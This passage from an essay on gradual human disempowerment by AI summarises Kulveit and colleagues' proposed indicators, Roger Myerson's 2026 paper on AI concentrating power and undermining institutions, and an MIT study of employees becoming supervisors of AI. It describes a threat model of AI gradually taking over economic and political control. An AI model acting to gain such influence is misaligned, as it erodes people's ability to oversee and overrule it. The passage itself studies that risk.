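Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to detect this, such as tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson also thinks AI could concentrate power and undermine political institutions. He proposes strengthening the local foundations of those institutions and considers how safety standards could rise even without formal regulation.

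So far, the evidence concerns jobs more than power. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. That alone does not show they have lost influence. It would help to know how often these supervisors overrule the AI, and whether their companies could still do the work without it.
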